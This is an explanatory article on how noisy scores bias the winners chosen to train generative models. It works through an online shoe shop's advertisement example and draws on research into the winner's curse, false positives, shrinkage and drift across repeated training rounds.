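# Training a generator on winners picked by noisy real-world scores: the winner's curse and how its errors build up

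## How a generator is trained on its own best-scoring outputs

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, code or designs after training on many examples. Developers can improve such a model by scoring many of its outputs with a test, training it further on the highest-scoring ones, and repeating the process with the improved model. We call the model in this loop the *generator*, an output selected for training a *winner*, and one pass through the loop a *round*.

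When a test is exact, such as checking the answer to a sum, a high score means the answer is right. Real-world tests are rarely exact. The number of people who click on an advertisement depends on both the advertisement and who happened to see it, so the top-scoring advertisements include some that are good and some that were lucky, and the generator trains on both.

### One round, from fifty advertisements to ten

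Suppose an online shop that sells running shoes asks the generator for 50 versions of an advertisement, which costs almost nothing. Of these, 25 lead with the low price, 15 lead with comfort, and 10 open with a question to the reader.

Next the shop scores each version by showing it to a random group of people and dividing the clicks by the views. This step uses the most resources. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, where every additional version uses up audience, delays the decision and shows more people a weak advertisement. In the paper's largest experiment, 50 versions of a promotional email went to 5.1 million recipients, about 100,000 per version on average. A model that predicted performance from the advertiser's past experiments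 helped to fill the list of candidates, but it could not replace the test. The version it ranked highest finished 43rd of the 50.

The shop then selects the ten versions with the highest click rates. (Other developers keep every version that scores above a pass mark.) The ten winners will tend to look better than they are, because good luck helped some of them into the top ten. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

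The last step is distillation, which here means training the generator to produce outputs like the winners, without using the forty losers. The developers give the generator the original request and a winning text, then adjust its parameters so that each word of that text becomes more probable given the words before it.

What this does to the generator is easiest to see in proportions. Suppose each price-led version has a 10% chance of reaching the top ten, each comfort version 20%, and each question 45%:

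| Kind of advertisement | Old share | Win probability | Expected winners | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 25% |
| Comfort | 30% | 20% | 3 | 30% |
| Question | 20% | 45% | 4.5 | 45% |

If the generator copies the mix of the winners faithfully, its next fifty advertisements will follow the last column. The rule behind the table is

new share = old share × win probability ÷ average win probability,

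where the win probability is the chance that a given output gets selected, averaged over luck, and the average in this example is 20%. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive this rule for language models in a more general form, with the chance of a high reward as the weight. Their own setting is simpler than the shop's, because they assume a deterministic score: the same solution to a mathematics problem always gets the same mark. Clicks break that assumption. An advertisement can reach the top ten on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, which is why the shop's table needs probabilities where theirs could have a plain yes or no.

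The rule is an idealisation, because a real network generalises from the winners and may also become more likely to write things that no winner contained. But the rule suggests that distillation mostly changes how often the generator produces what it could already produce. The evidence for this is mixed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compared the model before and after training on scored answers. After training, the most common answer among many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not rise. Singh and colleagues, using different models and a different training method, found that both measures rose.

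### Why developers distil at all

The shop could stop after the third step, run its best advertisement and leave the generator unchanged. Lee and colleagues do this, keeping their generator frozen. They get a good email from the experiment, but the generator is no better at writing the next one.

Distillation stores what the shop learned from expensive trials in the generator. The shop then gets question-led advertisements on the first request, for next season's shoes as well as the current ones, without paying for another fifty-way test. The next test also starts with better candidates.

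In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested a language model of 7 billion parameters that solved 35.9% of a set of school mathematics problems in one attempt. Taking the most common answer from 100 attempts raised this to 48.7%, but used a hundred times the computation per problem. After they trained the model on its own correct solutions, it solved 41.7% in one attempt, so training stored a little under half of the benefit of 100 attempts in the model.

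A shop that keeps its spreadsheet of click rates can retest a suspicious winner, but once the generator has been trained on the winners, its parameters don't record which habits are based on 20,000 clicks and which on 20.

### From board games to live outcomes

The loop comes from game playing. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tried it on the board game Hex. The expert was a slow search that played out 10,000 simulated games before each move. A fast neural network, called the apprentice, learned to imitate the expert's choices, and the next expert used the apprentice to decide where to search. This assisted expert won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against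 the original. Most of the computing time went into producing expert moves.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models. It had a model write out its reasoning for thousands of multiple-choice questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it and repeated the process. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 36.6% to 68.8%, and to 72.5% when the model was also given the answers to questions it had failed and allowed to reason backwards from them. A year later, Yuan and colleagues gave the single-round version its usual name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning ("fine-tuning" is further training of a finished model). They drew up to 100 solutions per problem and removed the wrong ones and the near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates mattered because only about five of the roughly 53 correct solutions that the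 7-billion-parameter model found per problem were distinct. The method is still widely used, although according to Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, it is among the least documented in the field. It wastes the failed attempts by discarding them. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead put some wrong attempts before the right one in the training texts. In its smaller training run on one model, average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 27.9% to 34.0%.

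Reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods that train a model on rewards, differs from rejection sampling mainly in how it weights outputs. *DeepSeekMath* describes both as raising or lowering the probability of a sampled output according to a coefficient. Rejection sampling gives every winner a coefficient of one and every loser zero, whereas reinforcement learning can raise the probability of an excellent output more than that of a fair one, and can lower the probability of a bad one. It is unclear how much these graded coefficients help. In DeepSeek's comparison, the graded method, GRPO, beat the simple filter. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found the filter competitive, and attributed GRPO's main advantage to ignoring questions on which every attempt had failed. For the shop, graded training would mean weighting each advertisement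 by its click rate, so an advertisement with a lucky click rate would get extra weight.

Most of this work used problems with known answers, but in 2026 developers began to run the loop on events as they happen. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to forecast. Each day the system collects around 2,000 yes-or-no questions from 72 websites, such as questions about the next day's temperature in Dallas, and keeps about 500. At 20:00 the model makes four separate forecasts for each question, searching the web and giving a probability each time. At 20:30 the next evening the system looks up what happened and scores each forecast. The score is the negative of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (one if the event occurred, zero if not), so higher is better. The system then updates the model by reinforcement learning rather than by a strict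 filter.

Han and colleagues ran eight such daily rounds on three small open models. Accuracy generally rose, and the stated probabilities came closer to how often the events occurred. They tested all the daily versions on one day with the same 500 questions, so an easy news day could not inflate the later versions' scores. Eight rounds is a short run, and the data were incomplete. Over five days that they checked, the system could not find outcomes for 35.65% of the questions on schedule and dropped them. If events that resolve late differ from the rest, the model trains on a skewed sample.

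Companies also train commercial models this way. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on its users' reactions and produces a new version every five hours.

### What a score contains

The shop wants clicks only because they can lead to shoe sales. The quality developers want is the *target*, which they usually cannot observe directly, and the *score* is what they can measure. For instance, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a steady signal. Several kinds of error can make the score differ from the target, and they behave differently.

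The outcome itself is partly due to chance. A reader who would have clicked may not do so because their bus has arrived. This is clearest in forecasting, since each event happens only once. A forecast of 70% scores −0.09 if the event occurs and −0.49 if it does not, and it may have been the best possible forecast either way.

A second problem is having too few trials for chance to even out. Suppose one advertisement has a true click rate of 3.0% and another 3.3%. With 1,000 views each, the first will get about 30 clicks, give or take five or six, and the worse advertisement will beat the better one roughly one time in three. With 100,000 views each, that almost never happens, but the test costs the shop a hundred times as much.

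More views do not correct for circumstances that all the outputs share. If the test runs in the week before a big marathon, every version will do well. This may be harmless within the round, because an equal lift for all fifty does not change their ranking. But if the shop compares scores from different weeks or uses a fixed pass mark, mediocre advertisements from a good week get through. Lee and colleagues guard against this by training their prediction model only on comparisons within one experiment, never on click rates from different campaigns. Even that fails if the circumstances help some versions more than others, as marathon week would help an advertisement that mentions marathons.

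A *systematic error* stays the same each time the shop runs the same advertisement, whereas the errors described so far are luck and would vary from one time to another. For example, an advertisement that seems to promise free shoes will draw clicks every week from people who leave when they see the price. Its score will be too high each time, and a larger test will only measure that inflated score more precisely.

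Put together, for each output:

score = target + systematic error + shared circumstances + individual luck.

Whether a wrongly rewarded output counts as luck or systematic error depends on what is repeated. The questions used by Zelikman and colleagues had five options, so bad reasoning reaches the right answer about 20% of the time. When it does, the same piece of reasoning will pass again if it is marked again, which makes the error systematic for that text. But the same way of reasoning will probably fail on a new question, so its first success was luck, and a generator carries that way of reasoning over to new questions. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts, they got more right answers from wrong reasoning, and the models they trained on them performed worse.

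The training step itself does not protect against wrong scores. *DeepSeekMath* notes that all the methods it compares rely entirely on the score, even though about 20% of the marks in a well-known set of reasoning steps are wrong, despite careful work by trained annotators. Some developers have added a safeguard by hand. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) trained groups of cooperating models in rounds. To reduce the risk of training on lucky guesses, it first looked for sequences of actions that reliably led to good scores, such as searching and then answering, and then picked the best example of such a sequence.

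Whether a safeguard of this kind is necessary depends on which of these errors enter the generator and whether they grow with each round. We can define this precisely by comparing two copies of the shop's generator. One trains on the advertisements with the best scores, and the other trains on the advertisements that are truly best, which no real shop could identify. An error has entered the first generator to the extent that it makes that generator's shares differ from the second's, and it accumulates if the difference grows from one round to the next.

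## The winner's curse in a single selection

The winner's curse appears even when the shop's test is fair, meaning that no advertisement's score is too high or too low on average. The size of the curse depends mainly on how much luck changes the scores compared with the real differences between the advertisements.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give the example of a decision maker comparing three options that are all worth zero. The estimate of each option contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who always picks the top option and believes its estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

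The winner's score is inflated more when there are more options. If the options are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the noise with two options, 1.54 with ten and about 2.25 with fifty. If all fifty of the shop's advertisements had a true click rate of 3%, and the shop showed each to 1,000 people, the highest measured rate would average about 4.2%.

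Real differences between the options reduce the error, because the best option then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbours, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. For a gap of two standard deviations, the corrected figure is 0.21, not 0.05, so the error shrinks more slowly as the gap widens than the paper suggested. Ben-Haim (2019) reprints the wrong figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

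Ben-Haim's notes also prove that the winner's average error, its score minus its true value, can't be negative, whatever the distribution of the noise. The proof compares the winner with the truly best option, which may be the same one. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, and its true value is at most as high as the best option's true value. So the winner's error is at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero because the test is unbiased and the scores don't determine which option is truly best.

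Errors that all options share do not produce the curse. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks one that is too high. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. So a marathon week that raises every version's score equally does not add to the curse.

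### Auctions and regression to the mean

The name comes from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. When several companies bid for the right to drill on the same land, each relies on its own experts' estimate of the oil. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and its estimate is probably too high. Thaler also describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

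In an auction, many people estimate the value of one object, and the winner pays a price that depends on the estimate. The shop makes one estimate for each of many objects and pays nothing extra for a high score. A bidder can avoid the curse by bidding less, and should be more cautious when there are many rivals. The shop usually benefits from having more candidates, because the top scorer of fifty different advertisements tends to be truly better than the top scorer of five, even though its score is more inflated.

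Regression to the mean is a related pattern in repeated measurements. If the shop tested all fifty advertisements again, the top ten would on average score lower than before and the bottom ten higher, both closer to the batch average. The winner's curse concerns the gap between a winner's score and its true quality. It does not require a population average for scores to move towards, and it appears even among three options with fixed, different values, as in Smith and Winkler's second example. When the shop selects on scores that contain luck, both effects occur, and a fresh test of the winners reveals both.

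### How much of a winner's margin is luck

An exact calculation is possible if true quality and luck both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. Leave systematic error aside for now, and measure everything from the average of the batch, which removes any circumstances that all versions share equally. Then, for each advertisement,

measured margin = true margin + luck.

Suppose the shop wants to estimate the true margin by multiplying the measured margin by some fraction. The best fraction leaves an estimation error that is uncorrelated with the score, since otherwise the score would contain useful information that the estimate ignored. Luck is independent of the target, so the covariance between target and score is simply the variance of the target (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The best fraction is therefore

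reliability = variance of the target ÷ variance of the scores.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. With normal distributions, an error that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so the same fraction applies to high, middling and low scores. It also applies to the average of any group that the shop picks by score:

winners' true margin = reliability × winners' measured margin.

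Animal breeders use the same formula, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much the offspring of selected animals will improve. Their version replaces reliability with heritability, the share of the variation between animals that is due to genes.

The measured margin depends on how strict the selection is. Breeders use the term "selection intensity" for the selected group's average margin in standard deviations of the score. For the top 10% of a large batch with normally distributed scores, the selection intensity is 1.75.

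Suppose the true click rates average 3% with a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points. With 1,000 views per version, luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. In units of 0.27 points, these standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. True differences account for 1/5 of the variance, which is the reliability. The top 10% score an average of 1.75 × 2.24 = 3.92 units above the mean, but their true rates average only one-fifth of that, or 0.78 units, above it. In click rates, the winners score about 4.06% but would average only about 3.21% in a fresh test.

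More views reduce the luck. Each fourfold increase halves its spread:

| Views per version | Spread of luck | Reliability | Measured margin of top 10% | True margin of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.20 | 3.92 | 0.78 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

As the test gets less noisy, the winners' scores fall and their true quality rises. A shop that judged its tests by the winners' scores would therefore prefer the worst test. Luck does less harm to the selection than to the scores. In the first row, four-fifths of the winners' margin is luck, but the shop still gets 45% of the improvement a perfect test would give.

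Stricter selection doesn't change the reliability. If the shop kept only the top 1%, the measured margin would rise to 5.96 and the true margin to 1.19, which is still one-fifth of the measured margin. This constant ratio depends on the normal distribution. If luck occasionally takes extreme values, as when a celebrity shares one of the advertisements, the highest scores can be almost entirely luck.

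### Correcting a winner's score

By the same formula, multiplying the winner's margin by the reliability corrects the inflated score. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Smith and Winkler recommend a more general version that combines each estimate with what was known about the options beforehand. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) tried their correction on simulated charities. The standard deviation was 100 for the true number of lives saved and 50 for the errors, which makes the reliability 0.8. The top charity's score was typically about 25% too high, as that reliability implies, and shrinkage removed the overestimate.

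The spreads are known in a simulation, but Ben-Haim objects that a real decision maker may have no good source for them. The objection is serious for a single decision about unfamiliar options, but the shop has fifty scores to learn from. It could run the same fifty advertisements twice, on separate groups of people, and use the correlation between the two sets of scores to estimate reliability. This estimate would be too high if the scores contained systematic error, because an advertisement that seems to promise free shoes would get undeserved clicks both times.

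Geneticists face the same problem when they test huge numbers of genetic variants and report the ones with the strongest effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a correction based on a result called Tweedie's formula, which needs only the size of the luck and the distribution of all the scores:

estimated true value = score + variance of luck × slope of the logarithm of the score distribution at that score.

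Above the peak of the distribution the slope is negative, so the formula lowers high scores. In the shop's example, the slope at a measured margin *s* is −*s*/5 and the variance of luck is 4, so the estimate is *s* − 4*s*/5 = *s*/5, the same as before. The formula also works when true quality does not follow a normal distribution. But it requires the losers' scores as well as the winners', so a shop that throws away the forty losers' results cannot use it.

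### Why the top scorer is still the best choice

It is easy to conclude from the winner's curse that choosing the top scorer is a mistake. Usually it isn't. Shrinking every margin by the same fraction leaves the order unchanged. If all the scores are equally noisy, and the shop had no reason beforehand to expect more from one version than from another, the version with the highest score also has the highest expected click rate. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same point about decisions in general: the choices are not bad, but a naive forecast of their results is too optimistic. (With unequal noise the order can change, because a very noisy option more easily gets a freak score.)

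The inflated score does harm when the shop compares it with something outside the test. Suppose the shop's current advertisement has run for years and has a well-established click rate of 3.5%. The new winners, at 4.06%, seem clearly better, but their expected rate is 3.21%, so replacing the old advertisement would lose clicks. Companies make similar errors when they forecast the benefits of product changes. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the experiments companies select for launch often have overstated effects, especially when the experiments are too small to measure them well.

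A simple filter gives every winner the same weight in distillation, so inflated scores matter less than they may seem to. Training is the same whether the shop believes a winner's click rate is 4.06% or 3.21%. Noise still makes the generator worse, because the filter keeps some lucky advertisements instead of better ones.

### When outputs only pass or fail

When developers keep every output that passes a test, there is no margin to shrink. The winner's curse instead takes the form of false positives, which are bad outputs that pass.

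Suppose a model solves a problem properly in 10% of its attempts, every proper solution passes, and 5% of the bad ones pass too. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are good and pass. Of the 900 bad ones, 45 pass. So 45 of the 145 winners, or 31%, are false positives, although the test catches 95% of bad solutions. In general, if *a* is the chance that an attempt is good and *e* the chance that a bad attempt passes,

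share of false positives = (1 − *a*)*e* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*).

With the same test, false positives make up about 5% of passing answers on a problem the model solves half the time and 83% on one it solves 1% of the time. The share is highest on the hardest problems, which are the ones where developers most want the model to improve.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this formula to study what happens when a model gets many attempts at each problem. The formula does not include the number of attempts, so if a developer knew *a*, a pass on the eighth attempt would be exactly as trustworthy as a pass on the first. But the developer doesn't know *a*, and seven failures are evidence that it is low. A pass after many failures is therefore probably on a hard problem, where a larger share of passes are false.

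Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of attempts, on the assumption that all values of *a* were equally likely beforehand. For one pass in *N* attempts, their average works out at

*Ne* ÷ (1 + *Ne*).

When 5% of bad attempts pass, this gives 9% for two attempts, 29% for eight and 44% for sixteen. The calculation uses the same *e* for every problem, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The increase would be smaller if the answers to hard problems were also harder to guess.

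To check the prediction, they had an 8-billion-parameter language model attempt each problem up to eight times, and kept the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. They sorted these passing solutions into three groups by how many attempts the model had needed to get both a pass and a failure on the problem. Three mathematicians with doctorates then examined 100 solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. False positives made up 28% of the solutions where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight.

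With only 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. The pattern also fits the formula fairly well if about 17% of bad attempts passed, which would give 25% for two attempts, 34–40% for three or four and 46–58% for five to eight. Two language models that judged 1,000 solutions per group found the same rising pattern but much lower rates. One flagged 24.4% of the hardest group as false positives and the other 12.6%, so a developer who relied on such a judge to clean the training data would miss many false positives.

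### Whether more attempts make training data worse

It might seem to follow that developers should allow few attempts per problem. Rao and colleagues tested this by training three models for four rounds, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem. Their training method uses pairs of solutions to the same problem, and makes the passing one more probable relative to the failing one. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests, in per cent:

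| Model | Before training | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |

With sixteen attempts per problem instead of two, Llama had three times as many training pairs but performed slightly worse, which Rao and colleagues attribute to lucky guesses. But the two Qwen models did slightly better with sixteen attempts, and when they trained Llama on 5,000 pairs at every setting, its score stayed between 21.3% and 21.4%. Extra attempts add both false positives and good solutions to hard problems, and in these experiments the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. The clearer disadvantage of sixteen attempts is that each problem took about five times as long to process.

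In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues deliberately made the test worse by replacing the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the problems, so that a model could pass by answering zero. The Llama model found a solution matching a false answer in 4.3% of samples with two attempts and in 28.1% with sixteen. Despite having fewer false winners, the model trained with two attempts did far worse in the end, falling from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth, while the model with sixteen attempts went from 19.5% to 19.1%. Rao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of useful training pairs, but that explanation is incomplete at best, because the two-attempt model lost only 11.8% of its pairs to the false answers.

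The paper's own method tries to get useful training data from hard problems without waiting for a lucky pass. The model makes two attempts. If one passes and the other fails, they form a training pair. If both fail, the model gets one of its failed attempts and the correct final answer, and writes a corrected solution. The model could invent steps that lead to the answer it was given, so the method removes the final answer from the corrected solution and checks whether the model can reach it again from the remaining steps alone. Solutions that pass this check form training pairs with the failed attempts.

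This method scored 22.2% on Llama, compared with 21.7% for two attempts without correction and 20.7% for sixteen. On Qwen3-4B it scored 57.5%, just below the 57.8% for sixteen attempts, and took about a fifth of the time. With the false answers in place, its score rose from 18.3% after the first round to 20.4% after the fourth, the best final result of the three methods. Without the check, its score on Llama fell to 21.0%, below the score for two attempts without correction.

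The gains on clean data are small, but the method held up better than the alternatives when the answer key was wrong. But it needs an answer key. When an advertisement fails, the shop knows only that few people clicked, and has no correct answer for the generator to work backwards from.

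## What the generator inherits from its winners

The shop has no answer key to check its winners against, so it trains the generator on ten advertisements that probably scored well partly by luck. Whether this luck does lasting harm depends on what the generator learns from them.

### Why luck matters only through the chance of winning

Plain distillation trains the generator on the winners' texts but not their scores, so the inflated scores never reach it. Training makes the winning texts as probable as possible, and because probabilities must add up to 100%, the best fit gives each text a probability equal to its share of the winners. With very many winners, that share is the text's share of the original outputs times its win probability, divided by the average win probability. Luck can therefore affect the generator only by changing how likely each text is to win.

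Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove this rule in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their setting resembles Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. Enlarged pictures end up in public datasets on which developers train later models. In the proof, a user picks one of *K* pictures, and better pictures are more likely to win but not certain to. The rule divides by the average win probability, which is 1/*K*, so no picture's share can grow more than *K*-fold in a round. (For the shop, which keeps a fifth of its advertisements, the limit is fivefold.) The proof assumes unlimited pictures and a model that can reproduce any mix of them exactly.

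For the shop's normal distributions, we can calculate how luck changes the win probabilities. These are the chances that an advertisement reaches the top 10% of a large batch:

| True click rate | 1,000 views each | 16,000 views each | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.73% | 2.7% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 3.00% (average) | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3.27% | 17.5% | 19% | 0% |
| 3.54% | 33% | 87% | 100% |

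Luck brings the advertisements' chances of winning closer together. With 1,000 views, the best of these four advertisements loses two times in three, and the average one sometimes wins. But a better advertisement never has a lower chance of winning than a worse one. Similarly, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that when users choose among pictures, a picture they like more gets a larger boost, whatever the current mix.

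### The same result as a covariance

Biologists use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to describe how selection changes the average of any trait in a population. It also shows how luck in the scores affects every trait of the generator's outputs.

Let *w* be an output's win probability divided by the average win probability, so that new share = *w* × old share, and let *z* be any trait we can put a number on, such as length. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the equation in a few lines. The change in the average trait is the sum of (new share − old share) × *z* over all outputs, which equals the sum of old share × (*w* − 1) × *z*. Since *w* averages one, this is the definition of a covariance:

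change in average trait = covariance of *w* and *z*.

In the shop's original example, price-led, comfort and question-led versions had win probabilities of 10%, 20% and 45%, and their values of *w* are 0.5, 1 and 2.25. If *z* is one for a question-led version and zero otherwise, the change is 0.2 × (2.25 − 1) = 0.25, and the share of questions rises from 20% to 45%, as before.

The full equation has a second term, the average of *w* times the change in *z* during copying. It is zero if the generator reproduces its winners faithfully.

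Now suppose that every advertisement has the same amount of luck and that the luck is unrelated to any of its traits. If traits and scores follow a joint normal distribution, the winners' average trait shifts by their measured margin times the slope of the trait on the score. That slope is the covariance of score and trait divided by the variance of the scores. Luck adds nothing to the covariance, because it is unrelated to the trait, so we can replace the score there with the target. The measured margin is the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the scores, which leaves

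change in average trait = selection intensity × covariance of target and trait ÷ standard deviation of scores.

Luck affects only the last term, which is the same for every trait. In the test with 1,000 views, the standard deviation of the scores is 2.24 units instead of 1, so the generator changes in the same direction as it would under a perfect test, but every trait moves only 45% as far.

### The case that luck is harmless

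It seems to follow that luck only slows the process down, and there is good support for this view. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random noise to each score in the picture-choosing model. If the noise has the same distribution for every picture, the generator ends up producing the same best pictures as it would without noise. With a very large number of candidates the noise even cancels out completely in each round, because it multiplies every picture's weight by the same factor. (This depends on how the users choose. A top-10% cut-off has no such exact cancellation.)

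In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for pass/fail tests. They subtract the rate at which bad solutions pass from the rate at which good ones pass. If the difference is positive, their equations predict that bad solutions eventually die out, and test errors affect only how long this takes. If it is negative, bad solutions take over.

The win-probability formula gives the same answer for a simple filter. Each round multiplies the odds of a good solution by the pass rate of good solutions divided by the pass rate of bad ones. If 10% of a model's solutions are good at the start, and the test passes all of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, the odds grow twentyfold each round and more than 90% of the solutions are good after two rounds. If the test instead passes 60% of good solutions and 50% of bad ones, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.2 each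 round, and getting past 90% takes 25 rounds.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose when the difference in pass rates was positive and fell when it was negative. The runs made only two passes over the training data, so they support the predicted direction of change better than the claim that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy.

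The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but real training can break them. If some outputs have more variable scores than others, strict selection favours the variable ones. A systematic error makes whatever the test overrates more likely to win. Unlike equal luck, these errors don't slow learning evenly. Even a perfectly fair test leaves two problems, the limited number of winners and the scores that some systems keep after selection.

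### Random drift when there are few winners

The win-probability formula gives the average result over many repetitions, but the shop trains on one set of ten winners. If the length of an advertisement has no effect on clicks, the average length of ten winners will typically differ from the generator's average by 1/√10, or about 0.3, standard deviations. The generator copies this accidental difference, and the next round starts from there. After four rounds, the typical distance from the starting point is about 0.3 × √4, or 0.6, standard deviations. The direction of this drift is random, and a perfect test would not prevent the drift.

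Biologists call this genetic drift. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* (Doerr and Zheng, 2019) measures it in search programs that repeatedly fit a simple probability model to the best of its own samples. If a fraction *p* of the samples has an irrelevant trait, the new fraction after training on *n* winners has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If half of the shop's advertisements have such a trait, training on ten winners gives the new fraction a standard deviation of 16 percentage points per round.

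Doerr and Zheng prove that chance eventually removes an irrelevant trait or gives it to every sample, and that the expected number of rounds this takes is proportional to the number of winners. A standard approximation from population genetics gives about 14 rounds for ten winners. Testing more candidates doesn't slow this if the shop still keeps ten, because the losers don't affect how common the trait becomes. Variety also shrinks without any selection. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to a small sample of its own output eventually loses all its spread.

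Luck in the scores makes drift more important because it weakens selection for quality without reducing drift. Say the shop keeps the best ten of a hundred advertisements, and a trait has a correlation of *r* with the true click rate. If each advertisement gets 1,000 views, selection moves the trait by about 0.78*r* per round, which exceeds the typical drift of 0.3 only if *r* is above about 0.4. With a perfect test, selection moves the trait by 1.75*r*, and a correlation of 0.18 is enough. Many useful features probably have weaker effects than that.

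Drift is a minor concern for a developer with 10,000 independent winners, because it is only 0.01 per round. But winners are not always independent. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and *Break Step* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which all requests in a round share the same random numbers. The variance per round in a rare word's share is then about a thousand times what it would be with 2,100 independent samples. If the system also reuses the same random numbers in every round, the errors build up in the same direction instead of partly cancelling.

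### Scores that outlive the selection

The argument so far relies on the generator receiving texts without scores. Some systems keep the scores, and then a lucky result can go on affecting later rounds.

An old score can serve as a threshold. *RankEvolve* (2026) and *EvoRank* (2026) use a language model to propose edits that improve programs for search engines. Both store each program with its scores, show the scores to the model, and use them to help decide which programs it will edit next. *RankEvolve* scores its programs on fixed collections of searches, so a second test would give much the same result. But if a shop used the same design with click rates, a lucky score would stay in the archive.

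Suppose the shop stores the typical winner, with its measured rate of 4.06% and true rate of 3.21%, and replaces it only when another advertisement scores higher. A better advertisement with a true rate of 3.5% would lose even if its test measured that rate accurately. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) warns that search methods that use this rule to store the best solution of each kind often end up with mostly lucky, inferior ones. For this reason, many researchers score the current best solution again in every round, which *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) calls common practice.

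However, retesting can backfire. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, study a program that improves a string of *n* zeros and ones by changing one digit at a time. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and with probability *q* the test misreads one random digit. If the program keeps old scores, it finds the perfect string in an average of at most about (1 + *q*)*n*² ÷ (1 − *q*)² steps. For 100 digits and a misreading in half of all tests, the bound is 60,000 steps, compared with 10,000 without noise. If the program retests the current string at every step, even rare misreadings can make the search impractically slow for long strings, because a nearly perfect string will eventually get a terrible score by bad luck and be replaced by a worse one.

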